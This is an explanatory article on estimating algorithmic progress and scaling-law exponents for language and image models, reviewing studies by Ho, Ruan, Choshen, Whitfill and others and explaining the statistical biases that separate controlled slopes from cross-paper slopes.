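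Some of the uncertainty comes from how one counts training data. The preferred formula uses the number of distinct tokens. Counting repeated passes through the text as new data shortens the halving time to 3.0 months, or to 1.7 months if one assumes a single pass whenever a paper doesn't report the number. There are good reasons to count only distinct tokens, since some models were trained for more than 100 passes and repeated text has diminishing returns. Adjusting for diminishing returns gives 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how one treats the unreported numbers of passes.

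Changes in testing practice could also look like algorithmic progress. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to one model's training data lowered its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia passages from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so this change equaled nearly four years of progress. They expected such differences to affect few models, and a fit restricted to models trained on the benchmarks' own training text still showed the compute needed for a given performance halving every 5.7 months. By a rough calculation, the trend toward giving models longer passages improved performance 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress did. They counted this trend as partly algorithmic, because newer methods make long passages practical.

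The study's best-known figure comes from extending the pooled rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. At one halving every 7.5 months, the compute requirement halves 14.4 times, a factor of about 22,000. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 58 percent of that growth came from compute. The study's Shapley calculation attributes an even larger share to compute, 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance.

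Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. They cautioned that some new methods may help small models little, so a tiny model with every modern technique might still not match a much larger one. Their direct comparisons also showed slower progress than the fitted trend. Among models that performed about as well as the earlier systems Megatron-LM and ALiBi, the compute used halved every 12 and 17 months, respectively. Over nine years, those rates would give gains of roughly 600-fold and 90-fold, though the comparisons cover only a few models and years.

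To measure the effect of the Transformer, the team added a constant factor that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The estimated reduction was 5.4 percent, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. By this estimate, the Transformer was worth about two years of the field's progress. The gain was nearly the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵, partly because the formula gives Transformers and older designs the same exponents.

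### Estimates for recent models

Anson Ho, the first author of that study, reviewed the published rates in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Including their error bars, the estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho distinguishes two methods. The first follows the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability:

1. Choose a narrow range of scores on a benchmark or an index of benchmarks.
2. Find the models in that range, with their release dates and training compute.
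3. Keep each model that used less compute than every earlier one.
4. Fit a line to the logarithm of compute against the release date. Its slope is the rate of progress.

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the scaling law, but each line usually has only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that difference over a year gives 5¹², or about 240 million times a year. Another line gave 30,000 times a year. Results like these make an average misleading, so Ho puts more weight on the median.

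Using this method, an analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025 found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, with a weighted average of about 60. Its overall guess was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. These are rates for catching up, meaning reproducing a capability that already exists. Catching up can take much less compute than being first, because a small model can be trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. The calculation counts the small model's compute but not the teacher's, so it can overstate the fall in compute needed to reach a capability without such a teacher.

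The second method in Ho's review is to fit a statistical model to performance, compute and time together, as in the studies of image classifiers and language models above. A recent version comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Developers abandon most benchmarks once models score near 100 percent, which makes long trends hard to follow. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

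capability = k · log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within three generations of Llama models, so the slope comes from models that differ mainly in scale. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured its growth among the most capable ones. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

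Each Llama generation had only four models, and the result depends strongly on which generation the slope comes from. Llama and Llama 2 gave gains of 5 and 4 times a year. Llama 3.1 had a flatter slope, 0.12, and gave a gain of 20 times a year. The team could not explain the difference and was more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. The overall range was 1 to 50 times a year.

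| Study | What it measures | Method | Yearly reduction in compute | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7 times | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | Statistical model | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
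| Catch-up estimate reviewed by Epoch AI | Benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200 |

The higher rates for recent models don't necessarily show that progress has sped up. Language-model loss reflects only the first stage of training, while benchmark scores also include gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train specifically for the tests. Ho's best guess, after allowing for all stages of training, is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

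Ho finds even this guess puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, although their designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of the gain. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and scored much higher on MMLU, gives a lower estimate of 2 to 5 times a year.

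Later publications have not settled on a rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, gives 3 to 60. Over three years, the second range implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 27 and 216,000. The rate matters for laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, because regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score with openly available models fell about threefold a year. This is the price of using a model, so it is not direct evidence about training.

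### Equal algorithms and equal gains

The statistical models in the table assume that a model's release date determines the quality of its algorithms, apart from random variation. In Ho and colleagues' formula for language-model loss, two models from the same month with the same size and data have the same predicted loss, whoever built them. But according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), shared algorithmic progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while differences between developers' own methods changed the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If the developers with the best methods also buy the most compute, a regression can attribute some of the effect of those methods to compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this bias could be large.

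The same models also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment that gives reason to doubt this. Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer the same compute as a 1989 handwriting-recognition network and found that it performed poorly. The Transformer's advantage evidently appears only with more compute. The Rosetta Stone team also warned that the yearly gain might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but did not have enough data to test this.

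When a new method's advantage grows with scale, a trend over time can be misleading about the source of the gains. Suppose a method invented in 2017 saves half the compute in small models and 90 percent in large ones. As training compute grows, the measured saving rises from twofold to tenfold even if nobody invents anything after 2017. If we fit a formula that assumes equal gains at every scale, we may count that increase as new algorithmic progress. It's hard to separate new algorithms from the effect of scale using published models, because newer models also tend to be larger. Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained old and new designs at several scales to see how much of the 22,000-fold gain they could reproduce.

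## Comparing models within and across families

Retraining several designs at several scales is expensive, but many developers have already done part of this work by releasing model families, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family is close to a small controlled experiment. A researcher can pool dozens of families, as in a cross-paper estimate, and still compare each model mainly with others in its family.

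The simplest way to do this is to give every family f its own constant and all families the same slope:

log(error) = a_f − b · log(C)

A lower a_f means that the family gets more out of the same compute.

### How pooling changes a slope

In this invented example, three families all have a scaling exponent of 0.10. At equal compute, each new family's error is 13 percent lower than the previous family's, the same reduction that quadrupling compute gives within a family. Each new family also starts at ten times the previous one's compute budget.

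| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50.0% | | |
| 10²¹ | 39.7% | 34.6% | |
| 10²² | 31.5% | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| 10²³ | | 21.8% | 19.0% |
| 10²⁴ | | | 15.1% |

A single line through all nine points has an exponent of 0.13. This implies that halving the error takes about 200 times the compute, but any one of these developers would need about 1,000 times. The difference is omitted-variable bias, because the pooled exponent includes some of the effect of better recipes.

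Pooling families can also make the exponent too low. If the developer with the best recipe had trained the smallest models and the one with the worst recipe the largest, the pooled exponent would be 0.07, and halving the error would seem to take about 20,000 times the compute. A regression with a separate constant for each family gives 0.10 in both cases. It works here because the example assumes the same slope for all three families, but real families may have different slopes.

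### From benchmark scores to capability measures

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this idea to 77 pretrained language models from 21 families. In its data, models from different families can score very differently after training with similar compute. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 31 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Qwen1.5-14B used slightly less compute and scored 69 percent.

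Their method works as follows:

1. Collect each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things.
2. Compress the scores with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums that vary most between models. Three sums capture about 97 percent of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captures nearly 80 percent.
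3. Treat these sums as measures of capability, S, and fit a line for each family: S = θ_f · log(C) + ν_f. Both the slope θ_f and the constant ν_f can differ between families.
4. For a new task, fit one S-shaped curve that converts capability into accuracy, with the same constants for every family.
5. Fit that curve to weaker models and use it to predict the accuracy of stronger ones.

In the standard split, the team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested them on 30 larger ones. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table compares these predictions with those of a curve based on compute alone. The errors are root mean squared errors, in percentage points.

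| Task | Error using compute alone | Error using capability measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |
| School mathematics with written-out reasoning | 21 | 8 |

The capability measures do much better, but they use information that a forecaster wouldn't have. The method predicts a large model's accuracy on multiplication from that same model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone must already have trained it. The results are good evidence that abilities rise together in much the same way across families, but weaker evidence of how capable a model that hasn't been trained yet will be at a given level of compute.

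A developer needs the family's own line from step 3 for that. The lines fit well, with an R² above 0.9 in all 12 families the team plotted. But many families have only three to five models, and a straight line easily fits three points. The slopes for the first capability measure range from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for OPT, an older Meta family, to 0.58 for CodeLlama.

Some of this spread probably comes from the benchmarks. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, compute grows about 500-fold, while the MMLU score rises only from 26 to 27 percent. The test is too hard for the whole family, so it doesn't measure what the larger models have learned, and the slope is nearly flat.

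Ruan and colleagues also express capability as the compute Llama 2 would have needed to reach it, a compute-equivalent gain with Llama 2 as the reference. Their lines for the first capability measure imply that Qwen1.5 at 10²³ FLOP matches Llama 2 at 2.6 times that compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP the gain is only 1.8, because the Qwen1.5 line is flatter. The difference in slope could be noise, since the comparison uses only three Llama 2 models.

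### One slope or many

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, argue that a separate slope for each family makes the model too flexible to estimate from so few points. They say Owen's 2024 analysis has the opposite problem because it includes no family-specific terms. Ho and colleagues summarize Owen's result as showing that benchmark performance is moderately predictable from compute.

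*Sloth* gives all families the same slopes but each family its own constant for every skill, so one model is enough to estimate a new family's constants. These constants absorb whatever the family's models have in common, such as data quality. *Sloth* treats parameters and training tokens as separate inputs, because two models with equal compute can divide it differently between size and data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on *Sloth*, work out the statistical theory for a similar model in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They say that Ruan's separate coefficients lead to poor fit and weak prediction.

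A shared slope can predict better than separate ones even when the families' true slopes differ, because an average over 30 families is less noisy than a line through three points. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of models for insurance pricing, fitted shared exponents across quite different architectures, and the fit explained 92 percent of the variation in loss above the floor. The study still calls the fit descriptive and says it doesn't replace each family's own exponents.

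### What families have in common

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, compared scaling curves using loss instead of benchmark scores. They gathered training records for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws with Hoffmann's three-term formula. In the standard test, they fitted the law to all but the largest model in a family, then predicted that model's loss.

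All five constants (E, A, α, B and β) often differed greatly between families, but the curves may differ less than the constants do. A and α rose and fell together, as did B and β, and three combinations of the five constants accounted for over 99 percent of their variation. Over a limited range of sizes, a higher A can largely cancel the effect of a higher α, so two families can have very different constants but similar losses.

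Even with the same training recipe, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values, can change the loss by up to 4 percent. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, lowering the loss that much would otherwise take more than twice the compute. In a family whose compute spans a factor of ten, a seed that lowered the largest model's loss by 4 percent would raise the slope between the smallest and largest models from 0.05 to about 0.07. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend training about five models of different sizes, which can be small, so that no single run dominates the fit.

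They also tested whether constants from one model family work for another. They took A and α from an earlier study and estimated the rest from a single model size in the new family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 percent. For OPT, the error in predicting the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was 37 percent from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent from one with 13 billion and 15 percent from one with 30 billion. Assuming that the largest model will be no better than the best smaller one gives an average error of 18 percent across families, which is lower than the error of two of the three OPT predictions.

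Extrapolation distance explains part of the difference, but OPT's 15 percent error occurred over a sixfold jump in size, slightly smaller than OLMo's sevenfold jump. Borrowing also failed for T5-Pile, which has separate parts for reading and writing text. A developer can try borrowing when the design is close to the source family and the extrapolation is short, but needs at least one more model to check the result.

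Choshen and colleagues found that including losses from partway through training made their predictions more accurate, as long as they excluded losses from the first 10 billion tokens. This contradicts the usual advice to use only finished runs. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding those early losses cut the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. The concern about learning-rate schedules remains, because the researchers tested predictions of the final loss, not of the exponent.

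### Design choices beyond size and data

Family constants show that recipes matter, but not which part of a recipe is responsible. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) replaced the family label with a description of each model's architecture and training data. They covered 92 open Transformers with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Where developers had not disclosed their data, the team had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and classified them as web pages, code, books and so on. They then trained decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks from these descriptions.

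Using design features as well as model size and token count to predict benchmark scores reduced the prediction error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. The largest gain was on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, guessing the median score gave an average error of 12.3 points. Most of the improvement over that guess came from size and token count, which reduced the error to 4.0 points, and adding the design features reduced it to 3.5.

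The share of computer code in the training data was among the most useful features. Models trained on a larger share of code had better programming scores, but those with more than roughly 20 to 25 percent had worse scores on language tasks. A share of 15 to 25 percent seemed to balance the two. Because this pattern could have come from something else that developers of code-heavy models do, Liu and colleagues' follow-up experiment is important. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed.

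Architecture had only small effects, but the sample included only standard text-generating Transformers. The finding therefore applies to variations on one design, such as different ways of encoding word order, and can't show how much the field gained by moving from LSTMs to Transformers. The trees also don't provide a scaling exponent, since they can't extrapolate beyond the sizes in the data.

### Compute ceilings over time

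In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the one a developer faces: given a compute budget for pretraining, what score can a model reach after post-training (the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason)? They used about 5,000 models with existing scores and evaluated another 2,400 themselves. They fitted a ceiling, an S-shaped curve in log compute that 98 percent of models should fall below, rather than an average. They preferred this to the best score at each budget because the best score depends heavily on how many people tried.

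To check whether the ceilings changed over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a ceiling to each of the first three, and tested each ceiling on the models from the next period.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
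| BBH | Varied hard reasoning | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning over long texts | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some movement, mostly early |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |

"Stable" means the share of new models below the old ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This standard is lenient because twice as many models as intended could exceed the ceiling, and a ceiling set far too high would be off by only 2 points. The S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. A second measure, which also penalizes ceilings that are too high, was stable on the same four benchmarks.

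The stable ceilings are hard to reconcile with the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls only about 1.3-fold in three months, which could be too small a change for this test to detect. But the newly evaluated models run to March 2026, and except in mathematics they mostly stayed under the old ceilings. If methods had improved tenfold in a year, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP in early 2026 should have matched the best models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Progress at fixed compute on these benchmarks was probably slower than that, at least among open models. However, the team chose most of the new models by popularity, so the sample may contain fewer models tuned heavily for these tests.

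In mathematics, the performance ceiling rose mainly for models with the most compute and hardly at all for those with little. A scale-dependent improvement would produce this pattern, though we can't identify the method behind it from the study.

Ceilings for a fixed model size moved much more. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates. Developers now train small models on far more text, so models of the same size can differ in training compute. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens and the smallest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion.

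### What a family does not hold fixed

A family constant removes only the differences that all members of the family share. Anything that varies with model size within the family, as training data often does, still affects the slope. In Ruan and colleagues' records, the Qwen1.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, those with 7 to 32 billion on 4 trillion, and the largest on 3 trillion. Every Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 290 per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest. Neither family follows a compute-optimal frontier like the one Hoffmann and colleagues traced, so their slopes measure something slightly different from the slope of such a frontier.

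Developers seldom report how carefully they tuned each model in a family. They have good reason to spend more effort on the one they most want to sell or publicize, and if that is the largest, the family's slope will be too steep.

Distillation can bias a slope the other way when only the small models learn from a stronger one. It can also distort comparisons between families. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, matched the smallest Llama 2 model's score of 44 percent on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues point out that this count excludes the compute used by another model to generate the training text.

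Training a model for a benchmark raises its score without a matching rise in general ability. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Benchmaxx, a model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which scored 83 percent on BBH. The next-best model with the same base scored 36 percent. They did not investigate the cause. One such model has little effect on a 98 percent ceiling, but if most developers start training for the same test, the ceiling itself rises. The team also checked whether models released after a 2025 mathematics contest had inflated scores on it, and found a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

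The training compute of many of the strongest models is unknown. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's scores on tests of multistep computer tasks from its other benchmark results, but they could not plot its scores against compute because OpenAI had not published how much it used to train the model. Even Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, has no compute estimate in their data because its training token count is missing.

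## Why the two kinds of slope differ

On ImageNet, the controlled experiment by Zhai and colleagues gave an exponent of 0.35, and the 2022 regression by Thompson and colleagues across published models gave 0.082. If both are taken at face value, halving the error takes about 7 times the compute by the first estimate and more than 4,000 times by the second. The gap is similar for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues' law has a compute exponent of 0.154, while Ho and colleagues got roughly 0.05 from published results.

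Several differences between the study designs contribute to these gaps. Some make the cross-paper slope flatter and others make it steeper, so they can cancel out and make two slopes agree by accident.

### Loss, error rate and benchmark score

Controlled experiments on language models usually measure loss, while cross-paper studies often have only error rates or benchmark scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reviews evidence that benchmark accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute:

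accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), where S = k · ln(C) + constant

Under this formula, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones follows a power law with exponent k, but the error rate does not. On log-log axes, the error rate falls with a slope of k times the accuracy. If k is 0.154, the slope is about 0.015 at 10 percent accuracy, 0.08 at 50 percent and 0.14 at 90 percent. A sample of weak models would give a much flatter line than a sample of strong ones, even if they all followed the same law.

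*Two AI Metrics Diverged* concludes that halving the error rate requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's law. However, halving the loss approximately halves the error rate only when accuracy is already high. The figure of 90 is also only for halving the part of the loss above the floor. Halving the whole loss would take far more compute or be impossible.

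The exponent can depend on the error measure even when one measure exactly determines the other. If every answer is either right or wrong, mean squared error is proportional to the error rate, so root mean squared error falls with half the exponent. Thompson and colleagues compared their ImageNet slope with a fourth-power bound derived for root mean squared error, and acknowledged that the two measures are not always equivalent. With this conversion, the bound for the error rate would be a square, and halving the error rate could take as little as 4 times the compute instead of 16.

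For language models, the link between loss and test performance is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. A downstream task is a test of something other than the next-token prediction a model learned in training. Gadre's team had related the error rate on such tasks to the loss L with the formula

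error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or was too noisy to follow a clear curve.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie's team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, the two groups of models followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which training collection looked better.

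The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of tasks and a strict definition of predictability. A task on which models improve suddenly counts as a failure even if larger models always do better. A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another whose models covered a wider range of losses. Even so, the figure is a good reason to check the task before converting a loss exponent into a benchmark exponent.

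In their later study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that loss corresponded to capability across changes in scale, hyperparameters, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. Controlled experiments usually keep the training data the same, but published models from different teams rarely share it. The choice of metric can therefore make a cross-paper slope steeper or shallower.

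### Missing floors and fixed datasets

Leaving out a floor makes the slope flatter. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted the same runs both ways and got an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99. A curve with two slopes gave exponents of 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. A single exponent for these runs is therefore an average that depends on which budgets the researchers tested.

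Cross-paper studies usually leave out the floor, which for ImageNet explains a large part of the gap but not all of it. With Zhai's exponent of 0.35 and floor of 9 percent, the slope of the total error rate is about 0.19 when the error is 20 percent. It falls to Thompson's 0.082 only when the error is just below 12 percent. The record in 2020 was 11.5 percent, so nearly all earlier models were on a part of Zhai's curve steeper than Thompson's slope.

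Ho and colleagues doubted that omitting a floor had distorted their language-model exponents, because adding one barely changed them. But the floor they fitted was almost zero for Wikipedia passages and about 0.1 for the Penn Treebank, so the formula was almost the same as before. Their test therefore could not show how a realistic floor, such as Hoffmann's 1.69, would change the exponents.

Fixed-size datasets have a similar effect. Zhai's team used up to 3 billion images, but ImageNet's training set has only about 1.2 million. A researcher who trains only on that set can use more compute by training a larger network or making more passes through the images, but can't add new images.

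Hoffmann's formula shows how much this can matter for text. Suppose a developer starts with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, which is close to the best split for that budget, and then increases compute a hundredfold. If the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.155. If all the extra compute goes into a larger model trained on the same 10 billion tokens, the average exponent is only about 0.09, and over the next hundredfold increase it is about 0.03, because the shortage of data causes nearly all the remaining excess. Published models that share a small training set will therefore have a flatter slope than models whose data grows with their size.

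### How studies count compute

A counting error that varies with scale changes the slope. If measured compute grows as the true amount raised to a power p, the measured exponent is the true exponent divided by p. For example, counting only the operations in a single pass through a network gives a number that grows with model size but not with the amount of training data. If model size grows as the square root of training compute, p is 0.5, and a true exponent of 0.10 is measured as 0.20. Using hardware time to measure compute can make the slope too flat if large models leave more of their chips' capacity idle, because hardware time then grows faster than the number of operations.

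*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* analyzes the effect of adding a constant number of parameters to every model's recorded size, as can happen when one researcher counts embeddings and another does not. Adding 10 million parameters doubles the recorded size of a 10-million-parameter model but barely changes that of a 1-billion-parameter model. The recorded range of sizes shrinks from 100-fold to about 50-fold, so an exponent of 0.10 against model size becomes about 0.12. Wrongly leaving out a constant number of parameters widens the range and lowers the exponent.

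*Logarithmic-time Schedules* documents at least three formulas in use for calculating a language model's compute. One leaves out the embeddings, one includes them, and a third also counts the operations that relate tokens to one another. A single experiment usually applies one formula throughout, but a cross-paper dataset may mix them. Mixing adds noise, and it can change the fitted slope if papers on small and large models tend to use different formulas.

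### Better algorithms and noisy compute

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes the cross-paper slope steeper. Errors in the compute estimates make it flatter. In the following invented example, the true law is

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.10 · log₁₀(C) − 0.03 · year

so ten times the compute lowers the logarithm of the error by 0.10, and a year of better algorithms lowers it by 0.03. The models' publication dates have a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Their compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and the correlation between date and log compute is 0.5.

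Suppose a researcher regresses error on compute and leaves out the year. A model with ten times the compute is on average 0.5 × 2.5/1.5 ≈ 0.83 years newer. The slope therefore includes the effect of 0.83 years of better algorithms:

0.10 + 0.03 × 0.83 = 0.125

Now suppose the researcher has only rough estimates of compute, with independent errors whose standard deviation is one power of ten. These errors spread the points sideways without changing the models' error rates, so the fitted line becomes flatter. The slope shrinks by the share of the variance in measured compute that is real:

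0.125 × 1.5²/(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.087

| Regression | Slope | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of compute | 0.10 | About 1,000 times |
| Year left out, exact compute | 0.125 | About 260 times |
| Year left out, noisy compute | 0.087 | About 3,000 times |
| Year included, noisy compute | 0.063 | About 60,000 times |

The two biases partly cancel in the third row. Adding the year to the regression removes the bias from better algorithms but increases the bias from noise, because the year accounts for some of the real variation in compute and none of the noise. Adding the year also inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress. Under the true law, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as doubling compute, but the regression in the last row gives an estimate of about 4.5 times the compute.

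With noise this large, about a third of the compute estimates are off by more than a factor of ten. If errors were typically a factor of two, a fit that leaves out the year would give a slope of 0.120, only slightly below 0.125. But in a sample with a narrower range of compute, where the standard deviation of true compute was half a power of ten, the same errors would flatten the slope by about a quarter.

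Estimates of training compute can be rough. When a paper doesn't name the chip that trained a model, researchers at Epoch AI may have to guess it from the institution and year. They also have to assume how much of each chip's capacity the run used. Errors that differ between models flatten the slope.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated the slope on the capability scale both within model families and across all models. Within families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Across all models, the slope was 0.22, which they considered too high because newer algorithms had arrived along with more compute. The pooled slope is about 30 percent steeper, a slightly larger difference than in the invented example before noise is added. Raising capability by one point takes about 390 times the compute by the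 within-family estimate and about 94 times by the pooled estimate.

Controlling for the year does not reliably remove this bias when new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, which counts as progress any growth that measured inputs don't explain. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way.

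### Which models researchers publish

A cross-paper dataset contains only models that someone decided to build and report, which usually makes the slope flatter. Large models are expensive and attract attention, so developers publish them even when the results are ordinary. Suppose a typical model has an error rate of 40 percent with 10²⁰ FLOP and 16 percent with 10²⁴ FLOP, an exponent of about 0.10, but researchers publish the small models only when their error is at most 32 percent. A line from 32 to 16 percent implies that halving the error takes 10,000 times the compute, when it actually takes about 1,000 times.

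The rules for including models in a dataset can have the same effect. A little over half the models in the *Rosetta Stone* data meet Epoch AI's standard for a "notable" model. A model can qualify if it cost at least $1 million to train, has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or achieved a record result. A model that cost less to train therefore has to be influential, popular or unusually good to qualify. In their earlier study of language models, Ho and colleagues also prioritized the best results when a paper reported ten or more models, which left out some weaker ones.

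### When developers match compute to their algorithms

Developers choose how much compute and data to use, and they may already know from small tests how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what this does to the estimates of Ho and colleagues. Whitfill extended their formula with a term, ε, that measures how much better a developer's algorithms are than that year's trend. To isolate the effect of training data, the analysis leaves out the floor and assumes a very large model:

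ln(L) = ln(B) − β · ln(D) − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and Y is the date. B is a constant, β describes how fast loss falls with more data, and β_year describes how fast it falls over time. The rate of algorithmic progress is r = β_year/β. A researcher who uses published results can't observe ε, so they have to leave it out of the regression.

Whitfill's theorem assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data lowers the loss and that algorithms improve. It also rules out extremely negative relationships between ε and ln(D), which would give the estimated β the wrong sign. Under these assumptions, the estimated rate of progress is too low if developers with better algorithms also use more data than others at the time, and too high if they use less.

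The proof uses the standard formula for omitted-variable bias. Let V be the variance in ln(D) that remains after removing its time trend, and let s be the covariance of ln(D) and ε divided by V. In a large sample, the regression gives

estimated β = β · (1 + s)

estimated β_year = β_year − β · g · s

where g is the yearly growth of ln(D). Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives

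estimated r + g = (r + g)/(1 + s)

The sum r + g is the growth rate of effective data, which combines larger datasets with better algorithms. A positive s makes data appear to reduce loss more than it does, so a smaller r + g seems enough to explain the observed fall in loss. Since the growth of actual data is known, the estimate for algorithms is too low by the same amount.

Whitfill gives reasons why s could be positive or negative. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make s positive. But a company with much better algorithms than its competitors may be able to release the leading model with only a modest dataset and have little reason to use more, which would make s negative.

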